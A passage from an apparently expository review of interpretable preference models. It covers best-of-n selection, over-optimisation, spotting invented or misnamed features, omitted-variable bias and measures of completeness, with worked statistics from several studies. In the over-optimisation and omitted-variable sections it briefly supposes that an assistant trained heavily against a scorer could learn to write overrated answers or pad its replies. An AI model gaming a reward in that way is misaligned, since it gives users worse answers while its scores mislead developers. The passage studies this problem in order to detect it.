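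When two methods are tested on the same pairs, the difference between them can be statistically significant even if their confidence intervals overlap. For example, two models might both be right or both be wrong on 700 of 800 pairs. On the other 100 pairs, the first is right 65 times and the second 35 times. The first is then 3.75 points more accurate, and the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 1.3 to 6.2 points. That interval excludes zero, even though the models' separate intervals overlap because each has a margin of more than 3 points.

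Arnaudo and colleagues made paired comparisons of this kind, drawing random subsets of equal size from two sets of features and averaging over the sizes. The 16 reliable features beat the features from the long prompt by 3.6 points (interval 1.8 to 5.4), the clearest separation among the proposed sets. The long prompt had an advantage because it contained replies from some of the test pairs, without their labels. But drawing subsets of equal size favours the smaller set, since a subset of 16 includes all of its features but leaves out 26 from the larger one. With both sets complete, the gap is 2.3 points.

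They compared the 16 reliable features with the full 29 in the same way. The reliable features were 1.0 point more accurate, but the interval runs from −0.1 to 2.2 with ratings and from 0.0 to 2.1 with repeated comparisons. Dropping the unreliable features therefore loses little accuracy, if any, and leaves fewer features for a person to read.

ChangeMyView is old enough to be in the scorer's training data, so the scorer might have memorized which replies succeeded. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 mini 1,600 exchanges with identifying details removed and asked whether each reply had changed the poster's mind. It was right 53.6% of the time, and telling it where the texts came from made no difference. If it had memorized the outcomes, the forum's name should have improved its accuracy.

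### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers use a preference model mostly to improve an assistant, so they also care about which answers it favours. Go and colleagues tested those answers in 2023 with best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a request and only the one the preference model scores highest is kept. People had chosen the 13 features, so these experiments tested how features are scored and weighted, but not how a language model proposes them.

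They compared their models with a standard reward model built on Flan-T5-XL, the smaller of their two scorers. They trained all the models on samples from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP, the Reddit collection from which Calderon and colleagues later took five of their domains. A small model then wrote 16 answers to each of 100 requests, and each preference model selected one answer per request. Claude 2 compared the selected answer with a random one of the 16. A preference model that selected at random would win half of these comparisons.

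| Selected by | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Features scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Standard reward model | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Reference reward model, trained on more data | 0.83 | 0.62 |

On HH-RLHF, the model with named features scored 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the standard model with the same underlying network. On SHP the gap is 0.02, well within the error. The GPT-3.5 results deserve less confidence because they come from one round of selection, while the others are averages over ten.

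Claude 2 judged the answers, and no people took part. Its instructions were to rate the answers' "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details", criteria that match four of the hand-written features almost exactly (helpfulness, relevance, factuality and enough-detail). This gives an advantage to a model that selects answers by those features, whichever answers people would have preferred.

An additional experiment raises doubts about how much the separate features contribute. With Flan-T5-XL's helpfulness score as the only feature, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 0.71. Adding the other features raised it to 0.74, with standard errors of about 0.03 on both figures. A single positive weight can't change the ranking of the answers, so using one feature amounts to asking a language model how helpful each answer is, with no training on preferences. This accounts for more than three quarters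 of the full model's lead over the standard model, so most of the advantage came from knowledge already in the scorer.

### Over-optimisation

Selecting from more answers makes the preference model's errors matter more, because an answer can get the highest score either by being good or by being overrated. This leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality lags behind or falls.

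We can calculate the size of the effect by assuming that an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed around zero, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average score and average quality of the selected answer.

| Standard deviation of errors | n | Score | Quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 256 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
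| 1 | 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The model with larger errors selects worse answers but gives them higher scores. Quality still rises with n here because the models have no rare flaw that causes extreme errors. Quality can fall if a model has such a flaw, for instance if it gives an enormous score to the 1% of answers that repeat a certain phrase. At least one of these answers appears in 15% of batches of 16 but in 92% of batches of 256, and the model always selects one when it appears.

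To measure the effect, Go and colleagues needed to know the true quality of every answer. They let an existing reward model, called the gold model, stand in for human judgment. It labelled the training pairs, and each method learned from these labels. The researchers then selected answers with each learned model, for increasing values of n, and checked whether the gold model's average score rose along with the learned model's. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two always rose together:

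| Learned model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Features scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard reward model | 0.665 | 0.057 |

On SHP, a higher score from the standard model was practically no indication of a better answer. Scores from the models with named features were much better indicators. The comparison favors GPT-3.5, because cost limited its test to n = 16, while the others went up to 256. The comparison between Flan-T5-XL's features and the standard model does not have this problem. But the gold model is only a neural network that resembles human judgment, so any flaw it shares with the learned models would go unnoticed.

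### Why a few weights can be enough

Every parameter fitted to data picks up some of the accidents of that data, and the models with named features had only 14, against the standard model's 3 billion. For a regression without a penalty, the expected extra loss per pair from estimating p weights with N pairs is approximately

p / (2N)

provided that N is much larger than p. For 14 weights this is 0.014 with 500 pairs and 0.0007 with 10,000. By comparison, guessing has a loss of 0.69, and a model that is right 66% of the time and always gives its choice a 66% chance has a loss of 0.64. The entire benefit of prediction in that case is 0.05. With 500 pairs, 14 weights waste about a quarter of it, and with 10,000 pairs almost nothing. With 4,096 weights, the number in the embeddings that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, the formula gives 0.2 even for 10,000 pairs. A penalty reduces this cost, but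 only by holding back the weights.

Go and colleagues observed the same thing without the formula. They fitted two copies of each kind of model on separate sets of pairs, selected answers with the first copy, and checked whether the second scored those answers equally high. If the two scores diverge as n grows, the first copy has fitted accidental patterns in its own training data. The scores stayed close for models with named features once each copy had more than about 500 pairs, but diverged for the standard model even with 10,000.

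This test can miss errors in the scorer, because the two copies with named features share it. If the scorer overrates confident nonsense, both copies will overrate it by nearly the same amount. Using few weights makes the model less likely to fit accidents in the preference data, but it doesn't correct the scorer. A heavily optimized assistant could still learn to write answers that the scorer overrates.

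Accuracy also depends on which few numbers the model keeps. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two pre-registered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Their method turns each proposed feature into a direction in the space of the 4,096 numbers and discards everything outside the resulting ten directions. This restriction raised accuracy on held-out choices and predicted significantly better than projecting the data onto random directions. This suggests that named features do more than reduce the number of weights, since random directions reduce it too.

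### When an opaque model should win

More preference pairs reduce the cost of estimating weights, but they don't supply a property that the features leave out. The model with named features therefore stops improving early, while an opaque model can keep learning. Suppose missing features cost the first model 0.01 in loss per pair, a fifth of the 0.05 above, and the opaque model behaves as if it had 1,000 free weights. The two are equally good when

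1,000 / (2N) = 0.01 + 14 / (2N)

which gives N = 49,300. With fewer pairs, the 14 named features predict better. With more, the opaque model does. The true numbers are unknown for any real model, and a good pretrained network may need far fewer pairs, but there should be such a crossing point wherever features are missing.

In two comparisons, the models that predicted best had more training data. On HH-RLHF, the highest win rate Go and colleagues reported, 0.83, came from a reference reward model that other developers had trained on larger datasets. On ChangeMyView, embeddings scored one point below the 29 discovered features when both were fitted on 400 pairs, but moved ahead when fitted on the whole training set of about 3,400 pairs. Arnaudo and colleagues didn't refit the discovered features on that larger set, so the features might also predict better with more data.

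An opaque model should also have an advantage when people respond to qualities that are hard to define briefly, such as the timing of a joke or faint condescension. A scorer that applies one definition at a time may miss these, but a network trained on enough choices could pick them up. This may explain the results in the safety domain, where the named features reached only 58% to 61%, while GPT-4o reached 67.5% when prompted to reason before choosing. Whether an answer to a risky request is acceptable often depends on how its parts fit together, which a weighted sum of separate scores represents badly.

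## How can an invented feature be told from a real one?

Held-out accuracy measures a preference model as a whole, so a model can predict well even if some of its features are invented. Fitting reliably removes features unrelated to the choices, but separate checks are needed for features that describe properties the texts don't have or whose names don't match their scores.

### Properties that aren't in the texts

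Suppose the proposer adds "cultural sensitivity" to the features for household questions. Neither answer about the wine stain shows any, so the scorer should record a 0. A feature that is 0 for every pair has no effect on predictions.

But the scorer may name a winner anyway. If it picks at random, the scores are noise and the fit gives them little weight. The problem is worse if the scorer credits cultural sensitivity to whichever answer seems better overall, which is plausible because ratings of different features tend to rise and fall together. The feature then predicts choices, and a reader would take its weight as evidence that people value cultural sensitivity.

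Asking for quotations is an easy way to guard against invented features. In *RewardExplainer*, a language model looks at the two answers separately and copies out the passages that show a proposed behaviour. The method drops the behaviour unless it is clearly present in the higher-scoring answer and absent or much weaker in the other. A simple program can also check that each quotation occurs in the answer. Someone still has to read a sample of the quotations, because a genuine one may be a poor example of the behaviour.

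### Reasons for random labels

A proposer that is told which answer won can nearly always find a reason for the result. Suppose two answers differ in eight independent ways, each equally likely to favour either answer. The chance that none of them favours the labelled winner is (1/2)^8, or 0.4%. GPT-5.4 mini named about eight differences per comparison in the online debates. If the person with the wine stain had clicked on answer B by mistake, the proposer could have cited its warmth or its explanation of the pigment, and either reason would have sounded sensible.

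A language model shown several pairs at once can still propose a feature that fits them only by luck. In a batch of five pairs, an unrelated property that differs in every pair has a 1 in 32 chance of favouring all five winners. Among 100 such properties, about three will match all five labels by luck.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features in preference data and a language model to name them. For 5,000 pairs of answers, the annotators had also written down why they chose as they did. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features on which the two answers differed most clearly. It still judged that 33.3% matched when the four features were chosen at random from those inactive for the pair. The gap suggests that the features capture something the annotators noticed,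 but an explanation can also seem to match a feature that doesn't apply.

A control with shuffled labels would show how many features the whole procedure finds by chance. A program swaps the label on each pair with probability one half, and the researchers then propose, score and fit features as usual. The shuffled labels no longer contain any preferences, so every feature that passes does so by chance. If 30 features pass with the real labels and 10 with shuffled ones, up to a third of the 30 may be false.

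Held-out accuracy should be 50% in this control. A clearly higher figure means information about the test pairs has leaked into the fit, for example because a pair was put in the training set and its mirror image in the test set, or the reverse.

In another version of this control, researchers shuffle only the labels shown to the proposer and fit the weights to the real ones. If the model predicts as well as before, the labels contributed nothing to the proposals. Calderon and colleagues came close to this control when they used another language model's labels, but those agreed with the human labels too often to serve as random labels.

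### How many unrelated features pass by chance

A feature unrelated to the preferences can seem important in the pairs the language model used to propose it, because the model chose it to fit them. If the feature is fitted on enough held-out pairs, the weight will be close to zero. A feature that predicts well will keep its weight on held-out pairs even if its name is wrong.

"Close to zero" needs a cut-off, though, and if there are many candidates, some unrelated features will pass it by chance. Suppose each candidate has 400 held-out pairs in which the two answers differ on that feature. If the feature is unrelated to the choices, the answer with more of it wins half the time on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. At the 5% significance level, a feature passes if its win rate is above about 55% or below about 45%, which is 1.96 standard deviations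 from 50%.

Of 100 unrelated candidates, about 5 will pass. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 candidates, each has to pass at 0.05% instead of 5%. Its win rate must then be at least 3.48 standard deviations from 50%, which raises the required win rate to about 59% (or lowers it to 41% for a property that people dislike). The chance that any of the 100 unrelated features passes is now at most 5%.

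The correction also discards weak features that are real:

| True win rate | Passes without correction | Passes with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated) | 5% | 0.05% |
| 53% | 22% | 1% |
| 55% | 52% | 7% |
| 57% | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | 98% | 70% |

A feature with a true win rate of 55% needs about 1,900 informative pairs to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. If the answers differ on the feature in only 2% of pairs, as in the earlier example of "warns about damage", that means collecting more than 90,000 preference pairs.

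Real features can be this weak. Even a weight of 0.25, larger than any in Calderon and colleagues' models, on its own gives a win rate of only 56%. The comparison is rough, because the L1 penalty shrank those weights and similar features split the weight between them. Still, a strict correction on a few hundred pairs would probably remove much of what the models learned.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false features among those it keeps, rather than the chance of keeping any false feature. It uses each feature's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the feature were unrelated to the choices. The procedure sorts the 100 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/100, and keeps the first k features. Suppose 20 of the 100 candidates are real and each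 has a true win rate of 57%. Bonferroni would find about 5 of the real features. Benjamini–Hochberg would find about 10 and keep, on average, fewer than 0.5 false ones. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore seems better for someone who wants to know what influences choices, unless a single false feature would do serious harm.

Bonferroni can also be too strict when candidates overlap, because it counts ten near-copies of "clarity" as ten separate tests. Shuffling the labels gives a cut-off that allows for this. A program shuffles the labels of the held-out pairs many times and each time records the largest distance from 50% among all the features. The cut-off is the distance that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. For 100 independent features with 400 informative pairs each, this again gives about 59%, but for 100 copies of one feature it gives 55%. The method needs no further calls to a language model,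 because the features and their scores stay the same.

### Does the name match the scores?

None of these cut-offs helps with misnamed features, such as the "friendly tone" score that really counts exclamation marks. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) tested names directly in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They got their features from a sparse autoencoder rather than a proposer, training it on the difference between the two answers' embeddings in each of more than 27,000 pairs. It produced 32 features without names.

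For each feature, GPT-5.1 read the five pairs with the strongest values and described the difference they had in common. One feature, for example, was described as a substantive reply to the request instead of a brief, generic refusal. A program then drew 100 more pairs with strong values, and for each one GPT-5-mini judged whether the description fitted answer A better, answer B better, or neither. If the description is right, GPT-5-mini should tend to pick A when the feature's value is positive and B when it is negative.

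A permutation test checks whether the description contains information about the feature. The program calculates how strongly the picks are associated with the feature's values, then shuffles the values among the 100 pairs many times, repeating the calculation each time. The description passes if shuffled values almost never produce as strong an association as the real ones. Wedgwood and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction here too.

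Descriptions of 18 of the 32 features passed, compared with only 4 of 32 for principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. The researchers also took features from a neural network that they had trained on the requests and answers to predict the AI judges' choices. These features scored 0.81 to 0.84 on a measure of predictive quality where guessing scores 0.5, while the other methods scored 0.61 to 0.67. But at most 6 of 32 had a description that passed, so high predictive power is no evidence that a feature's description is right.

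A name can pass this test and still be quite inaccurate. Suppose a feature's value is positive in half of the 100 pairs and GPT-5-mini always picks an answer. Guessing would match its sign in 50 pairs, give or take 5. After a correction for testing 32 features, about 66 matches are enough to pass, so the name could be wrong in a third of the pairs that show the feature most strongly.

Movva and colleagues had used an earlier form of the test. They checked each name on 300 random pairs in which the feature was active, including weak cases, and kept the name if judgments based on it correlated significantly with the feature's values. If the significance threshold is corrected for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, so a name may account for only 3% of the variation in the values. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a name as a starting point and reading pairs with a range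 of values. Publishing the correlation for each name would also help, since passing the test only shows that the name does better than chance.

The test works for any feature with a name and scores, but it needs a small change for features from a proposer. A sparse autoencoder calculates a feature's values without using its name, whereas a scorer starts from the name, so a second language model that reads the same name may well misunderstand it in the same way. A better check is to hide the name, have a model describe the five strongest pairs, and compare its description with the original name. A description such as "uses exclamation marks" would clearly not match a feature named "friendly tone". Arnaudo and colleagues similarly distinguish a feature whose scores track a property from one whose name also describes that property.

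Closely related properties are still hard to tell apart. If the friendlier answer also has more exclamation marks in 90 of the 100 pairs, the feature would easily pass the test under either name. Only the other ten pairs are useful for distinguishing the two, so it makes sense to look for pairs in which the choice of name changes which answer should score higher.

### Writing answers to match the weights

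Even a clearly named feature with a substantial weight may not be what the chooser responds to. Calderon and colleagues tested this for two AI judges and the reward model QRM, using 50 new requests from each of the eight domains. For each request, a language model wrote a plain answer, an answer after being told to consider the four features with the largest weights for that judge and domain, and an answer after being told to consider four random features. The judge then compared each of the last two with the plain answer.

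The table gives their win rates against plain answers in percent, counting a tie as half a win.

| Judge | Writer | Top four features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 85.9 | 65.1 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 63.4 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 68.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 57.4 | 45.8 |
| QRM | GPT-4o-mini | 55.1 | 44.1 |
| QRM | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 50.1 | 36.0 |

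The top four features did better than the random ones in every row, by 10 to 21 points. GPT-4o's gap looks smaller than Gemini-1.5-Pro's mainly because GPT-4o called so many comparisons ties, about 60% of them when GPT-4o-mini was the writer. Without the ties, the top four features won 96% of those comparisons and the random ones won 73%. The figures for Gemini-1.5-Pro are almost the same, 94% and 71%.

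Random features also helped when GPT-4o-mini wrote for the two AI judges. One likely reason is that they came from the same proposer, which proposed reasons to prefer an answer, so most of them describe good qualities. Some probably overlap with the top four. Telling a model to consider any four qualities may also lead it to write a fuller answer, which AI judges may reward. In the other four rows, the random features made answers worse than plain ones, perhaps because the writer changed its answers to fit qualities that didn't suit the request.

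Without the random features for comparison, the effect would have looked too large in the first row and absent in the last. The win rate in the first row was 85.9%, but more than 15 of the 35.9 points above an even split also appeared with random features. In the last row it was only 50.1%, yet the top four features did 14 points better than the random ones.

The control may not be entirely fair. Calderon and colleagues describe the random features as domain-specific, whereas the top four could include broad ones such as "accuracy". If the random features came only from the narrower lists, part of the gap may be due to broad instructions working better than narrow ones. A better comparison would use random features that are equally broad but have weights near zero.

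The test is also weak at catching misnamed features. If a judge rewards exclamation marks and the model names the feature "friendly tone", a writer that tries to sound friendly will probably add exclamation marks and win. Because the writer followed four features at once, the result also doesn't show which of them mattered.

The test doesn't show whether the features for human preferences are real, because no people compared the new answers. The human labels came from Reddit users' votes on old posts. The weights for human choices also come from a less accurate model than the weights for the AI judges, so success with the judges is little evidence that the human weights are right. A test of human preferences would need new participants to compare plain answers with answers written to follow the top features for people, with random features as the control.

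### Correlation and cause

A weight describes how a feature correlates with choices in the recorded pairs, and Calderon and colleagues state that their method is not causal. In their model of human choices, "authority" and "confidence" have some of the largest weights, while "accuracy" and "factuality" get none. The researchers suggest that voters without expertise favour answers that sound knowledgeable because they can't check the content. But the same weights would also result if people who know a subject write more confidently and voters are rewarding useful knowledge that the scorer did not detect.

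Movva and colleagues found an even more misleading case in one dataset, where answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than others of the same length. When the researchers read the pairs, these answers seemed to lose because sustainability had no bearing on what the users had asked. Dislike of the topic is an unlikely reason, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A developer who trained an assistant on these choices might still teach it to avoid the topic even when it is relevant.

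A direct test is to change one feature of an answer, leave the rest alone, and see whether the choice changes. Language models can do the rewriting. In an example from *RewardExplainer*, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy", which sounds more decisive but adds no information.

Most rewrites are less tidy. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it is supposed to change. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the effect of the typos as well. Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, back to its original state on the feature, and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for a warm tone and 0.4 for the absence of typos:

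| Version | Warm | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | no | yes | 1.0 |
| rewritten to be warm | yes | no | 1.6 |
| rewritten again to be cool | no | no | 1.4 |

The first two rows suggest that warmth is worth 0.6. The last two give the correct figure of 0.2, because neither version has typos. Such side effects are large enough to matter in practice. When Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of answers from HH-RLHF and then reversed it again, a reward model's scores for the answers did not return to their original distribution.

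The correction assumes that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their influence on the score adds to that of the feature. If the language model lengthens an answer when making it warmer and shortens it when making it cooler, the effect of length won't cancel out. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, also uses a baseline answer, a rewrite and a second rewrite, all of which GPT-4o wrote.

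Researchers also have to decide what a rewrite should leave unchanged. Reber and colleagues want only the feature to change, which matches the meaning of a weight. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the ideal rewrite also includes whatever follows from that change. If adding concrete steps makes an answer longer, the extra length counts as part of the effect, which is closer to what a developer who edits answers would see. The paper treats perfect rewrites as unattainable and approximates them with language models.

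*RewardExplainer* tests proposed reasons by rewriting answers. GPT-4o looked at 300 pairs of answers that a reward model had scored and named three behaviours per pair that could explain the higher score. Another language model then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For three reward models, adding the behaviour raised the score in 46% to 50% of cases, and removing it lowered the score in 44% to 47%. Both happened in only 35% to 38% of cases, so nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's reasons failed at least one of the two tests.

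Some of the reasons were genuine, however, because both directions succeeded together more often than the 20% to 23% of cases expected if the two were unrelated. Explainers that the researchers trained on the results of such rewrites did better, at 38% to 48%. These figures come from single rewrites, so side effects could have made any of the reasons look better or worse than it was.

A reward model can quickly score thousands of rewritten answers, but testing a feature on people requires collecting new choices. To see whether confidence itself wins votes, researchers could show people two versions of an answer that differ only in how confident they sound. If the true rate at which people choose the more confident version is 55%, a test at the 5% level needs about 780 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Collecting that many choices per feature is practical for a few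 features when an important decision depends on them, but hardly for several hundred.

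## What happens when an important feature is missing?

The checks for invented features can't detect a missing feature, because they all start from a feature on the list, for example by shuffling its scores or testing its name.

### How other features absorb the effect

Suppose people care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. In every pair one answer is more accurate and one is longer, and the longer answer is also the more accurate one 80% of the time. People choose the more accurate answer σ(1) = 73.1% of the time. Now fit a model whose only feature is length. In its data, the longer answer wins

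0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 63.9%

of the time, so length gets a weight of log(0.639 / 0.361) = 0.57, although nobody cares about it.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a linear regression, the bias equals the effect of the omitted variable times the slope of a line that predicts the omitted variable from the included one. The slope here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which would give a bias of 0.6, but the logistic curve makes the actual figure slightly smaller. If the longer answer were more accurate in only 20% of pairs, the weight would be −0.57, and at 50% it would be zero.

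More preference pairs don't correct the weight on length, which should be zero. With 400 pairs, the 95% interval for the weight runs from about 0.37 to 0.77. With 10,000 pairs, it narrows to between 0.53 and 0.61. Length would also pass most of the tests for invented features, because it predicts held-out choices and its name matches its scores. Only an experiment that lengthens answers without changing their accuracy would show that length itself doesn't affect the choices.

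Leaving out one feature can also hide another that matters. If people in the example also disliked length, with a weight of −0.66, the two effects would cancel and longer answers would win half the time. The fitted weight on length would be zero, and an L1 penalty would drop length from the model.

Omitting a feature also shrinks the fitted weights of features unrelated to it. Suppose accuracy is the missing feature, and concrete steps are independent of it and have a true weight of 0.8. The answer with steps wins 86% of the time when it is also the more accurate one and 45% of the time when it isn't. The average is 65%, so a model without accuracy would give steps a weight of 0.64. This does less harm, because the weights of all such features shrink in roughly the same proportion.

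The bias matters most when someone acts on the model. If a developer trains an assistant to score well on it, the assistant may learn to pad its answers, and then length no longer predicts accuracy. The model would still give a padded answer a 64% chance of being preferred to an equally accurate short one, when the true chance is 50%.

### Sixteen planted properties

To measure how often a procedure misses features, researchers need to know which features are there to find. Arnaudo and colleagues built their 200 cover letters for this purpose. The letters respond to a real Google advertisement for a security software engineer. A program assembled each letter from one of ten templates and set 18 properties, such as the applicant's degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate), the number of other programming languages (2, 5 or 9) and whether the letter shows experience with Python. The program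 varied the properties almost independently of each other and of the letter's length.

Sixteen of the properties were targets. The other two were controls: the total number of skills mentioned, which repeats information in other properties, and spelling errors, which the researchers regarded as irrelevant to the job.

A discovered feature counts as tracking a property if their correlation exceeds 0.4. When the researchers shuffled the letters, correlations reached only about 0.15. A feature counts as attributable to one property if it tracks that property and their squared correlation is more than half the sum of the feature's squared correlations with all the properties.

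| Procedure | Properties tracked | Attributable features | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 16 of 16 | 16 of 21 | 3.45 |
| One prompt with all letters | 13 of 16 | 13 of 21 | 0.26 |
| The same, scored 20 times | 13 of 16 | 14 of 21 | 3.42 |
| 27 samples of 40 letters, pooled | 12 of 16 | 11 of 23 | 2.35 |
| The same, scored 6 times | 12 of 16 | 11 of 23 | 3.27 |

The third row shows that the long prompt's smaller budget did not cause its problem. Scoring every letter 20 times raised the average correlation between a property and its best feature from 0.73 to 0.79, but it recovered none of the three missing properties, because a scorer rates only the features on its list.

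The long prompt's list has entries for 13 of the targets. The three it missed must be how selective the applicant's university was, how prestigious the employer was and how many languages the applicant knew, since the list has no entry for any of them. All three appear in the same sentence of every letter, alongside the degree, the years of experience and the number of products launched, which are on the list. So the language model evidently listed only half of what varied in that sentence. If recruiters favoured applicants from famous universities, a preference model built on this list could not reveal it.

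With the pooled samples, the failure seems to have come later, when a language model merged the proposer's 27 lists into 23 features. All 16 properties were somewhere in those lists, so the merge must have dropped some of them.

The perfect score for pairwise comparisons comes from a single run. When the researchers resampled the comparisons and repeated the grouping, the procedure usually tracked 14 or 15 of the 16 properties. They also drew 50 random resamples of the letters and ran both procedures on each. On average, pairwise comparisons tracked about two more properties than the other procedure (14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 25), even though resampling had cut the comparisons per letter from 40 to about 25.

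The result also depends on which properties count as targets. About a third of the letters contained 12 spelling errors and another third contained 5. Although the long prompt's list includes "mechanical polish", the scorer mentioned "writing polish" less than 1% of the time in the pairwise comparisons, and the feature failed both reliability checks. The researchers don't count this as a miss because they planted the errors as a distraction. But many recruiters react to spelling, and a model of their choices would lack a feature for it.

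Artificial letters make the task easier. Each property is a definite phrase with only two or three levels, and the properties are nearly uncorrelated. In real applications, a prestigious university and a prestigious employer often occur together, which makes them harder to tell apart and lets one take on some of the other's weight. But the templates differ in their openings and closings, so some features that match no planted property, such as "security philosophy", may describe real differences between templates. If so, the count of attributable features would understate precision. Nobody chose between the letters, so the experiment measures whether a procedure finds properties, not whether those properties explain anyone's decisions.

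### Long lists with little variety

With real texts there is no answer key, but a list of features can still be checked for how much ground it covers. Arnaudo and colleagues did this for ChangeMyView, the debate forum, by calculating each list's effective dimensions. The measure starts from the correlations between the features' scores. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, then

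effective dimensions = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four uncorrelated features have eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives 16/4 = 4 dimensions. If the four features are instead two pairs of duplicates, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, which gives 16/8 = 2 dimensions.

Random scoring errors would inflate the result, because errors in one feature don't correlate with errors in another. The researchers therefore scored every feature twice and used the correlations between the two sets of scores to remove the effect of these errors.

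The 16 features that GPT-5.4 proposed without seeing any data spanned about four dimensions, compared with about eight for 16 discovered features scored by repeated comparisons. If every pair of features in a list of 16 were equally correlated, four dimensions would correspond to a correlation of 0.45 and eight to 0.26. The number of dimensions for the proposed features levelled off before the list reached 16 features, so a longer list of the same kind would probably have added little.

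This suggests that a language model working from general knowledge names the same few virtues in different words. But variety alone doesn't make a list useful, since the 42 features from the long prompt also had many effective dimensions and yet predicted persuasion less well than the reliable features discovered from the comparisons. The features proposed without data were among the best predictors when only a few features were allowed, and with all 16 they came within a point of the reliable discovered ones. General virtues seem to account for much of what can be predicted about persuasion, and most of the additional variety has little or no effect on the outcome.

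### Signs of a gap in real data

If a model has every important feature, its errors on held-out pairs should look random no matter how the pairs are sorted. An overall comparison of predictions and outcomes can hide a missing feature. In the example with accuracy and length, the model predicts that longer answers win 64% of the time, and they do. The errors appear only when the pairs are sorted by something related to the missing feature. The longer answer wins 73% of the time when it is more accurate and 27% when it is less accurate, but the model predicts 64% for both groups.

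People can sort pairs by accuracy only if they suspect that accuracy matters. Often a label that comes with the data, such as the topic or the source, can stand in for accuracy. Suppose half the requests ask for advice, where the longer answer is more accurate in 90% of pairs, and half ask for calculations, where it is more accurate in 50%. Longer answers win 68% of the advice pairs and 50% of the calculation pairs, but a model with a single weight for length predicts 59% for both. With 400 pairs of each kind, these nine-point errors are almost four standard deviations from zero, too large to be chance.

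A regression with separate weights for each domain, like the one by Calderon and colleagues, would remove these errors but make the model more misleading. It would give length a weight of 0.78 for advice and zero for calculations, and its predictions would match the averages in both domains. A reader would conclude that people want long advice but don't care how long a calculation is, when they want accuracy in both.

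When no useful labels exist, researchers can train a second model to predict the first model's errors from the embeddings of the answers. If it does better than chance on new pairs, the errors follow a pattern. Some of that pattern may come from interactions between existing features rather than from a missing one, so someone still has to read the pairs with the largest predicted errors.

A model's errors can't help identify a missing feature if the two answers in each pair never differ on it. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the answers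 differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment. A preference about environmental content may barely show up in data like PRISM's. The remedy is then to collect pairs that differ on the missing feature, because a proposer can't find a feature that the data doesn't contain.

### The share of achievable accuracy

Another sign of a gap is that some other method predicts the same choices much better. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turn this comparison into a measure for economic models. Completeness is the model's improvement over a naive guess, divided by the largest improvement that any model could achieve:

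completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The lowest achievable error is above zero, because people in the same situation make different choices. To estimate it, the researchers use a lookup table. In one dataset, 179 students each stated what sure payment they considered equal in value to each of 50 lotteries. The table predicts the average response to each lottery, and no model that sees only the lottery can do better. Its mean squared error was 65.58. Expected value, the naive guess, had an error of 103.81, and prospect theory, a well-known psychological model of risky choice with four adjustable numbers, had an error of 67.38. Prospect theory is therefore

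(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 95%

complete. An error of 67.38 sounds large, but nearly all of it comes from differences between people's responses. A leading model of how people produce random-looking coin flips was only 24% complete.

For preference pairs, we can use accuracy instead of error, with a naive guess being right 50% of the time. The length-only model is right 63.9% of the time, and a model with a feature for which answer is more accurate is right 73.1% of the time. The length-only model's completeness is therefore 13.9/23.1, or 60%.

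A model's completeness depends on what information the ideal model may use. If the ideal model may use only length, it can't beat 63.9% either, so the length-only model is 100% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues use this distinction to decide what to improve. A model that predicts much worse than the best possible model with the same features needs a better formula, such as one that includes products of features. If it comes close to that best model but predicts much less than the full text would allow, it needs new features.

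On ChangeMyView, the 29 discovered features reached an accuracy of 62.63% and the expert-designed ones 63.75%. Treating the second figure as the ceiling gives

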